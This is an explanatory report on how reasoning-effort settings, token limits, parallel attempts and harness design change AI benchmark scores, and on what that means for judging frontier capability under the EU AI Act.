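# Test-time compute and reasoning settings in judging whether an AI model reaches the frontier

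## What does the EU test ask, and why does the model's setting matter?

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models are at the frontier of capability. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, such as writing, programming and translation. The central test is whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Measured capability depends partly on test-time compute, the computing that a trained model uses to produce an answer. This differs from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

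OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and lets users choose how much the model reasons before it acts. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, reports the model's scores on unfamiliar turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so the player must work out both the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at the "low" reasoning level and 62.7% at "max", although the model and the software around it were the same in both runs. A regulator who wants to know how capable the model is has to decide which score to use.

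The full results are less consistent than that pair suggests. With the control at "none", the model scored 35.2%, twice its score at "low". The run at "low" also cost more ($38,166) than the run at "max" ($26,098). This may be because a game takes many turns and a model that reasons more at each turn may need fewer of them, but ARC Prize does not break the costs down. The gap in scores also nearly disappeared when ARC Prize changed the harness, the software that presents the task to the model and carries out its moves. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes that it chooses to carry forward. In the alternative, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. It scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level in the alternative harness, and used 49% fewer tokens there on the games that it solved in both. A label such as "low"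 or "max" therefore identifies the control's setting but does not measure how much computing the model used over a whole task.

### Weights, tokens and reasoning effort

A language model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to input. Training sets the weights, and inference is the use of the model afterwards, with the weights fixed. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) describes the steps of inference. Software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a number. The model runs these numbers through its weights and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes through the weights.

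Engineers count this work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight for every token it generates (fewer if its design uses only some of the weights at a time). A model with 100 billion weights thus needs around 4 × 10^13 FLOP for a 200-token answer. If it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning first, it needs about 2 × 10^16, some five hundred times as much. The amount of training compute that matters most in the AI Act, 10^25 FLOP, would be enough for about five hundred million of the longer answers. But the developer trains the model once, whereas every answer requires new test-time compute.

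Long answers like these are typical of reasoning models. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards successful attempts), to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Users control how much a model reasons by setting its reasoning effort, usually on a scale from low to high or max. The model receives this setting as input alongside the prompt, and it has learned in training how to behave at each level. Its weights are the same at every level. In one example from Anthropic, the same prompt produces roughly seven times as many tokens at high effort as at a lower level.

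In Anthropic's models, effort also controls how many files the model reads, how often it checks its work and how far it carries a task before it returns to the user. A separate token limit, not the effort setting, cuts the answer off when the model reaches it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the default effort is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 and high on the company's other models.

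A tester who wants a reproducible score must therefore fix the model's setting, which consists of the reasoning effort, the token limit, the number of parallel attempts at each task, and the mode, such as with or without extended reasoning. The setting determines how much of a model's ability a test brings out, but much of that ability still depends on the weights, and extra computing has limits. Anthropic reports that its largest model, Fable, finished jobs in the company's own tests that the smaller Opus and Sonnet could not complete at any effort level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which plots each model's results at different reasoning levels as a line, shows that gains typically flatten out as thinking time increases.

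Testers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A capability index combines many benchmarks into a single score. For example, Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5* reports a score of 143 for that model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The combined score still depends on the model's effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 43 on the Intelligence Index at low effort, slightly below the median of 44 for models at a similar price, and 57 at max effort, far above it.

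### The legal test

The Act's term for frontier-level ability is "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64), reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines them as capabilities that equal or surpass those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition is relative, so the bar rises whenever a developer releases a more advanced model. It doesn't specify a score, a list of tasks or model settings.

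Under Article 51(1), as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 51*, a model can become a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in two ways. Under point (a), it qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which must be evaluated with appropriate technical tools and methodologies, "including indicators and benchmarks". Under point (b), it qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts, and must consider criteria in an annex to the Act. The European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples of these criteria: the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can access.

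Point (a) is hard to apply from the definition alone, but Article 51(2) supplies a shortcut, the compute presumption. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111 explains the choice of training compute, which was "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" when the Act entered into force. The count includes compute used to enhance the model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The threshold is practical as a legal trigger because a developer can often tell before training ends that a model will cross it. The European Commission's published answers on the rules for general-purpose models state that the provider (broadly, the company that places the model on the market under its own name) must then notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at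 the latest.

Under Article 52(2), the provider can challenge the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that the model does not present systemic risks despite its training compute. The Commission's answers expressly allow the argument that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop applying when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a failed challenge does not delay them. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, stresses that evidence that safeguards reduce a risk is not enough to rebut the presumption, and that the Commission keeps wide discretion over which models count as "the most advanced".

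Once a model is classified, its provider must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. If the model is open-source, the provider also loses the exemptions it would otherwise have. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

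### Where the setting could decide the outcome

A provider that has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model nevertheless falls short of the frontier. It will then have to compare its own model, the candidate, with a reference model that represents the most advanced ones. The provider has an interest in showing the candidate at a modest setting, perhaps the default that most customers use, and the reference model at its best. The comparison could then be misleading even if both figures were accurate. GPT-6 Astra's results illustrate how much the setting can matter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one best score per model. GPT-6 Astra falls well short of that at low effort in the standard harness and scores more than double it at max. (The list does not mark the harness behind each figure, so this is a loose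 comparison.) Admittedly, a provider that advertises its scores at maximum effort would find it awkward to argue for a lower setting before the Commission.

The interests are reversed when the Commission considers designating a model that stayed below 10^25 FLOP. The presumption does not apply, so the case has to rest on the model's capabilities or reach. A smaller model might match the reference model only after long reasoning or many attempts at each task. The Commission could cite those results as evidence of equivalent capabilities, and the provider could reply that almost no customer pays for such a setting. Recital 111 gives both sides some support, because its criteria include a model's scalability as well as the number of its users. According to the recital, the full range of a model's capabilities may also become clearer only after release, so a later test at a higher setting could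 change the assessment.

The setting also matters when the Commission writes rules for all models. Article 51(3) requires it to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published preparatory work in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, including a methodology that combines a model's results on a diverse set of benchmarks into a measure of capability that could be used to identify high-impact models. A cut-off on such a measure would need to specify a setting. If the cut-off on the Artificial Analysis index were 50, for example, GPT-6 Astra would fall below it at low effort and above it at medium, where it scores 52.

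Published scores would not settle the matter by themselves, because they depend on a setting that someone chose. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* generally reports each model at its highest available effort, but on one coding benchmark it shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort next to Claude Fable 5.2 at "xhigh". There may be good reasons for this, but a regulator that took its reference values from the table would also be adopting its choice of settings.

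In all three situations, the Commission needs to know which setting should count when it compares a candidate with a reference model. The compute presumption does not include the compute a model uses after deployment, which also raises the question of whether training compute still indicates how capable a model is.

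## How does spending more computing on an answer improve it?

Extra test-time compute can go into one long attempt at a task or several separate ones. In a long attempt, the model writes more intermediate steps, each of which can build on earlier ones. With separate attempts, called parallel sampling, the model starts from scratch each time, and a person or program then has to choose among the results. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies known methods this way and adds hybrids, which make several attempts and then refine them.

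### Longer chains of reasoning

A model that has to answer at once must fit the whole calculation into a single pass through its weights. Writing down intermediate results removes that restriction, because the model uses its earlier tokens to compute the next one. In theory, a transformer (the standard design for language models) that can write enough intermediate steps can compute anything that a circuit of reasonable size can, as *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) explains.

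Earlier language models made little use of extra computing when answering. Generating more tokens does not fix an answer if the model never goes back to correct an early mistake. Working with Google's PaLM 2, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that prompting alone did not get models to revise their answers effectively. They had to train one version of the model to make revisions and another to check individual steps. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) add in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* that earlier models' drafts were often too weak to be worth developing and that the models handled long contexts badly.

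*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded answers for a correct final result and for keeping to a simple format. Training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The answers grew steadily longer, and the model began to re-examine its steps and try alternative approaches, although DeepSeek did not reward length or prescribe a way of reasoning. Its accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Late in training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

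Long chains of reasoning typically include trying several approaches, returning to an earlier point when one fails, and checking for errors, according to *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025). To see why going back helps so much, suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row, and the model has a 50% chance of making each one correctly. Without corrections, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts (0.5^10). If it recognises each wrong choice and tries again, it needs about twenty choices on average to finish. *Let Me Think!* (2025) studied puzzles about paths through a graph and found that one long chain can match exponentially many short ones. The models in these experiments also learned to use longer chains with each round of reinforcement learning.

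Making a model write more does not by itself make it more accurate. In experiments reported in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), a model rewarded for longer responses wrote considerably more, but its accuracy stayed about the same. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a small open model before and after reinforcement learning to find the source of the gain. They let the original model write the answers but used the trained model's choice wherever the two preferred different tokens, which was about 4% of the time. This raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%, and nearly doubled the length of the answers. Inserting words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule did not have the same effect. At least in this small model, reinforcement learning seems to have mainly taught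 it when to check a step or change course, which in turn made its answers longer.

### Effort controls and token limits

The model learns in training how to respond to the effort setting, so a level does not correspond to a fixed number of tokens. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page for developers, describes the setting as a behavioural signal, not a strict budget. At low effort the model still reasons about hard problems, but less than at higher levels. Even the highest level does not guarantee that the model reasons before every reply. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* notes that a model may skip reasoning when it is only processing output from a tool such as a search engine, and that it tends to reason less per request as a conversation grows longer.

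Two models tested at the same reasoning level, such as "high", may use different amounts of computing. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Claude Sonnet 5, and recommends that developers test each level again when they switch. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic says that most of the gain from more computing is already present at "high", and recommends "max" mainly for measuring the upper limit of what the model can do.

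A token limit is a cruder control because it cuts the model off. In OpenAI's interface, the limit covers both the hidden reasoning and the visible answer, so a model can run out of tokens while it is still reasoning, sometimes before it has written anything the user can see. The user still pays for the reasoning, and the attempt counts as a failure on a benchmark. OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start working with its reasoning models. Under a tight limit, a model can score worse at high effort than at low effort because it runs out of tokens.

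### What the extra tokens cost

The rule of thumb of two operations per weight for each token gives the cost of an answer as

FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × generated tokens.

Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for a given token, and each takes part in one multiplication and one addition.

The main omission is attention, the part of the calculation in which the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Its cost grows with the context, meaning all the text the model has in view. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, therefore use a longer formula for each token:

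FLOP ≈ 2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × width × context length).

Layers are the successive stages of the network, and width is the number of values it uses to represent each token. For the earlier example of a model with 100 billion weights that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the simple formula gave about 2 × 10^16 FLOP. If the model has 80 layers and a width of 10,000, attention adds about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, or 80% more. (Ellis-Mohr and colleagues count attention at half that rate, which would make it 40%.) Ten separate attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take only about 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP in all, for the same total number of tokens. The simple formula is adequate for short answers but can give far too low an estimate for long ones, unless the model's design limits how much of the context each token attends to.

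### Several attempts at the same task

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 0.2) and makes ten independent attempts (k = 10), the chance that all of them fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one success is about 89%. Repeated attempts are therefore likely to produce a correct solution even to a problem the model usually fails.

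Brown and colleagues gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software faults, an open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and applying it to a benchmark average can be badly misleading. A model that scores 20% may have a 20% chance on every problem, in which case ten attempts raise its score to 89%. But it may instead solve a fifth of the problems every time and the rest never, so its score stays at 20% however many attempts it gets. Most benchmarks fall between these two cases.

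### Choosing among the attempts

Coverage counts a problem as solved even if nine of ten answers are wrong, which assumes someone can identify the right one. A benchmark has an answer key, but a user with a new question usually does not.

The simplest substitute is a majority vote. On a yes-or-no question with 11 attempts, the vote is correct if at least six of them are. If each attempt independently has probability p of being correct, the probability that the vote is correct is the sum, for j from 6 to 11, of C(11, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(11 − j), where C(11, j) is the number of ways to choose j attempts out of 11. If p is 0.6, the vote is right about 75% of the time. If p is 0.4, it is right about 25% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. Voting makes the model's more likely answer even more likely, whether or not that answer is correct.

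As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model is right more than half the time, as Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows. This can be lower than the accuracy of a single attempt. Imagine a test on which the model has a 90% chance on half the questions and a 30% chance on the others. One attempt scores 60% on average, 11 votes score about 54%, and a very large number of votes scores 50%. The experiments in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found the same pattern in practice: extra votes helped on easy questions and hurt on hard ones, so that overall accuracy could first rise and then fall. (If a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes, provided the errors are scattered.)

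A verifier is a program or model that judges the attempts instead of counting them. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can establish whether a proof is valid. For software, a test suite runs the code on examples with known results. Test suites work well but have faults. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same code. In a set of 122 programming contest problems, the tests for 35 rejected some solutions that the benchmark listed as correct.

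If the tests sometimes accept wrong solutions, making more attempts can help only up to a point. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are correct, and the tests also pass 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the solutions that pass will be wrong, whether the model makes a thousand attempts or a million.

Where no such tool exists, developers use another language model as the verifier, but its scores may not separate good answers from bad. In one set of 180 scores reported in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55. Verifiers also need test-time compute. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models find errors in individual steps of mathematical proofs, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B improved from 61 to 75 points when it could reason for longer. Running a smaller version of the model several times in parallel made little difference. Using more compute for checking isn't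 always the best use of a budget, though. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combined voting with a verifier that needs little compute because it only assigns scores. For the same amount of computing, this combination was up to 15.3% more accurate on AIME problems than a verifier that writes out its own reasoning.

### Why gains follow the logarithm of compute

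On many tasks, each tenfold increase in test-time compute adds roughly the same number of points to a model's score. OpenAI presented its first reasoning model, o1, with a chart showing this pattern, which Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reproduces. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. A steadily rising line on this chart therefore means that each additional point takes more compute than the last.

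For parallel sampling, the pattern follows from the mix of easy and hard problems in a benchmark. For example, a model might have a 10% chance per attempt of solving each problem in the first quarter of a benchmark, 1% in the second, 0.1% in the third and 0.01% in the last. The formula above then gives an average coverage of 19% with 10 attempts, 43% with 100, 68% with 1,000 and 91% with 10,000. Each tenfold increase brings another group of problems within reach and adds about 24 points to coverage.

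Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out the general case in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On any single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially as k grows. The average over a benchmark can still improve slowly, because a few problems have tiny success rates. If there are enough of these, the average failure rate falls only as a power of k, roughly a × k^(−b), where a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. Replacing the hardest problems would therefore change the shape of the curve even if the model stayed the same.

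Longer chains of reasoning need a different explanation, since their steps aren't independent attempts. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues model reasoning as a random search through a network of skills, where each task requires several skills in succession. They derive that accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, which matches what developers observe. Their model is highly simplified, so it is only one possible explanation for the pattern.

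### Combined modes and agents that work for hours

Developers sell modes that use more computing than their ordinary ones, under names such as "pro", "heavy" and "deep think". OpenAI's "pro" mode is separate from the effort setting, so a user can run it at medium effort, for example, and a tester cannot identify the setting from the effort level alone. The mode does more work for each answer and combines it into a single reply, and OpenAI charges for all the tokens involved. OpenAI's description does not specify whether this work consists of parallel attempts, longer reasoning or both.

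Combining methods can help because each partly makes up for the others' weaknesses. DeepSeek's model scored 77.9% on AIME with a single long answer and 86.7% when the company took a majority vote over 16 such answers. The best combination depends on the task. Snell and colleagues found that revising one answer repeatedly usually worked better on easier problems, because the first draft tended to be nearly right. Fresh attempts were more useful on harder problems, where the first approach was often wrong. By choosing the method according to difficulty, they matched the results of plain parallel sampling with about a quarter of the computing.

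Agents make such choices themselves. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools, looking at the results and deciding when to stop. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) examined whether working this way is a better use of computing than starting over. They gave four agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, up to 100 million tokens each on 14 open-ended problems with numerically scored solutions, such as speeding up a program.

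The comparison used Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing. Parallel sampling, which keeps the best of several attempts, gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in attempts, whatever the task. When the best of n attempts is compared with the best of m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best overall, so the odds that it comes from the first group are n to m. With ten times as many attempts, the odds are ten to one.

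Several agents at first improved faster than they would have through fresh attempts, because they built on their earlier work. Their progress later slowed, and at the largest budgets all four agents gained less from additional tokens than they would have from fresh attempts. On one packing puzzle, with the same total number of tokens, three medium-length sessions scored 264 points more than a single long one and 355 more than ten short ones. The strongest human contestants continued to improve for days on a programming problem where the agents' scores had leveled off. Newer models have overtaken those in the study and may keep improving for longer. But a tester who gives an agent one very long session can underestimate what it would achieve with the same budget divided across several sessions.

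### Why the gains level off

Test-time compute helps a model use what it has learned, but on its own it supplies no new facts. Snell and colleagues expected it to help most when a model already has the necessary knowledge and the difficulty is in drawing inferences from it, and they saw very little gain on the hardest questions. Brown and colleagues found an extreme case in the Pythia models, which were trained on little code and solved none of a set of programming contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. If the probability p of solving a problem in one attempt is zero, the probability of solving it in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is also zero. An agent with a search engine can look up some of what it lacks, so this limit applies most strongly to models without tools.

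Extra computing helps less once a model already solves most of the problems in a benchmark. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of long-running agents. On this curve, the gain from a given percentage increase in time is proportional to q × (1 − q), where q is the current score, so an agent at 90% gains about a third as much as one at 50%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes three regimes: weak models mostly repeat their failures, middling ones gain a great deal, and strong ones gain little. Since the same model can be in a different regime on each benchmark, no single figure describes how much it benefits from extra computing.

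Without a way to check answers, accuracy plateaus even when the model finds the solution. In a test by Brown and colleagues, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the mathematics problems with 100 attempts per problem, and to 98.4% with 10,000. But when they selected the answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, accuracy rose at best from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. Rare correct answers don't change which answer is most common, and the scoring model failed to pick them out.

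Errors that repeat across attempts have a similar effect. If a model misunderstands a question in the same way every time, its attempts agree but are all wrong. Liu proposes a test for this on yes-or-no questions that takes little compute, in which the model is run twice on questions with known answers. If exactly one run is correct more than twice as often as both are wrong, a vote among three runs will beat a single run on average. If both runs usually fail together, voting helps much less.

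A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, which particularly constrains long chains and agents. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, the software condenses it into a summary, which may omit details that matter later. Liu and colleagues found that the agents lost their advantage over parallel sampling after the first few summaries. In ARC Prize's results, GPT-6 Astra came close to full marks at every effort level once the harness preserved its hidden reasoning. This also suggests that how a system manages its context can matter more than the effort setting.

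Some of these limits change as methods improve. In early 2025 Forethought observed that many techniques reached plateaus that no amount of additional computing could overcome, but also that OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model. A plateau therefore depends on both the model and the method, and a better method may raise it without changing the model's weights.

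Performance may also appear to level off only because the test was small. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) places the plateau at the largest budget that still produced a statistically detectable gain over the previous one. With few tasks, small improvements are hard to distinguish from chance, so this method can find a plateau where a larger test would still show progress.

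## How much do scores change from one setting to another?

Changing the setting can leave a model's score unchanged or move it by more than 40 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The clearest evidence comes from tests that keep the weights fixed and vary only the test-time compute.

### OpenAI's o3 in 2024 and 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of its reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the preview solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished puzzles with 6 attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. The second run used 5.7 billion tokens, about 170 times as many as the first. At $80 per million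 tokens, the price of OpenAI's later o3-pro, the second run would have cost $4,560 per puzzle and the first $26. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the gain of nearly 12 points came from parallel sampling, not from longer chains of reasoning. The gain was a little over 5 points per tenfold increase in compute.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored much lower than the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% on the same set at low effort and 53% at medium. The released o3 used less computing per answer, but it also differed in other ways. OpenAI confirmed that it was a different model, tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the preview, but not the released model, directly on puzzles from the benchmark's public training set. We therefore can't tell from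 the drop how much the extra computing raised the preview's scores. But customers could not buy the amount of computing used to get those scores, which matters if a regulator wants to use the best recorded result of an advanced model as its reference.

At high effort, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were correct. If the missing answers counted as wrong, as they do on the ARC Prize leaderboard, the score would be about 30%, lower than its score at low effort. ARC Prize excluded the run because the puzzles o3 answered first tended to be easier. A rule about settings therefore has to specify how to treat unfinished tasks.

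### Puzzles and games in 2026

The table gives the scores of two newer models at each effort level. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 are from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the grid puzzles. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are also from ARC Prize and are for the ARC-AGI-3 games in the standard harness. Costs are per task for Opus 4.8 and for the whole run for GPT-6 Astra.

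| Effort | Opus 4.8, ARC-AGI-1 | Opus 4.8, ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 35.2% ($49,791) |
| low | 88.0% ($0.67) | 62.2% ($1.68) | 17.5% ($38,166) |
| medium | 91.5% ($0.91) | 71.7% ($2.39) | 38.6% ($48,090) |
| high | 92.0% ($1.04) | 72.1% ($2.74) | 54.8% ($40,705) |
| xhigh | – | – | 59.3% ($37,317) |
| max | 92.5% ($2.33) | timed out | 62.7% ($26,098) |

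Opus 4.8 solves most of ARC-AGI-1 at low effort. Going from low to high raises the cost by about half and adds 4 points, while going from high to max more than doubles the cost and adds another half point. On ARC-AGI-2, its score varies by about 10 points across settings, with nearly all of the difference between low and medium. GPT-6 Astra gains 45 points between low and max on the games, and its score is still rising at the highest settings, though more slowly.

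Small differences between neighbouring levels can be due to chance. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 88.3% for that model on ARC-AGI-2 at high effort and 90.4% at max. ARC Prize's task-by-task results for the benchmark's 120 public tasks show that the model solved eight at max that it missed at high, and three at high that it missed at max. If the two levels were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. On ARC-AGI-1 the model scored 97.5% at both levels.

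The harness also changes how much computing a model uses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's own, where it used a sixth as many output tokens. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its models, but ARC Prize found the same pattern when it tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness of this type. The cost fell from $23,457 with no reasoning effort to $17,332 at max effort, while the score stayed close to 100%.

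A regulator therefore could not assume that the run with the most tokens shows the most capability. For long interactive tasks, it would need to know what information the model could retain between steps.

### Mathematics and knowledge questions

Scores on competition mathematics depend heavily on the setting, provided the problems are neither too hard nor too easy for the model. Epoch AI publishes scores for 2025 models at different effort levels or reasoning-token limits. The mock AIME contains problems in the style of the American competition, and FrontierMath contains much harder ones, up to research level. The last column shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

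| Model and setting | Mock AIME | FrontierMath | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 22% | 3% | 136.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16,000 tokens | 47% | 4% | 138.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 32,000 tokens | 53% | 3% | 139.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64,000 tokens | 58% | 3% | 139.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended reasoning | 36% | 5% | 138.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 32,000 tokens | 78% | 10% | 142.5 |
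| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 78% | 19% | 142.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 87% | 20% | 144.1 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 87% | 25% | 150.0 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 91% | 27% | 149.6 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 36 points on the mock AIME between no extended reasoning and the highest reasoning limit, but it gained nothing on FrontierMath, where nearly every problem was too hard for it. Scores can also stay flat when a model solves nearly every problem. The newsletter Natural 20 reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad at medium, high and extra-high effort. A tester who ran only Mythos 5 on that olympiad, or only Claude 3.7 Sonnet on FrontierMath, would conclude that effort makes no difference.

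On difficult mathematics, gains between model generations have been far larger than any of these effects. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives scores from Epoch AI's tests at maximum effort. Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest tier, while Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026.

The ECI moves less than the mock AIME because it also includes benchmarks on which reasoning helps less. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 by Epoch AI. When the index appeared, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that a model could complete, as measured by the research group METR. Extended reasoning alone raises Claude Sonnet 4.5 by nearly that much, 4.4 points. Differences of half a point mean little. For example, GPT-5 has a slightly higher index at medium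 effort than at high, although its scores on both mathematics benchmarks are lower at medium effort. The index uses whatever results are available for each version, which may come from different benchmarks.

Reasoning helps less on knowledge questions, since it cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. The leading models also score close together on these questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI lists scores between 92.6% and 96.0% for six models from three companies, each at its best effort level. Even a small effect of the setting could change their order.

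### Coding and long agent tasks

Extra attempts at a coding task can raise a model's score even when the effort level stays the same. OpenAI tested its models on SRE-Bench, where they have to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If each of Sol's attempts had had an independent 55.9% chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four. Most of the tasks it failed at first were evidently much harder for it than average, so extra attempts could do little to close its gap to the newer model.

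On tasks with many dependent steps, an agent can use a far larger budget before its progress levels off. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested agents on long exercises in simulated computer networks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) reports that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million increased the agents' progress by up to 59%, with no plateau in that range. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have understated what the same model could do, and even one that stopped at 100 million might have.

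Tests at the highest settings take a lot of time and money. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that, at max effort, the model took an average of 44 minutes per task on the company's index, at a cost of $26.54 per task. The model used 275 million output tokens to complete the whole index, almost four times the median for comparable models.

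### When more reasoning lowers the score

Higher effort does not reliably improve an agent's results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, in more than 21,000 runs. In most comparisons between effort levels, accuracy was the same or lower at the higher level.

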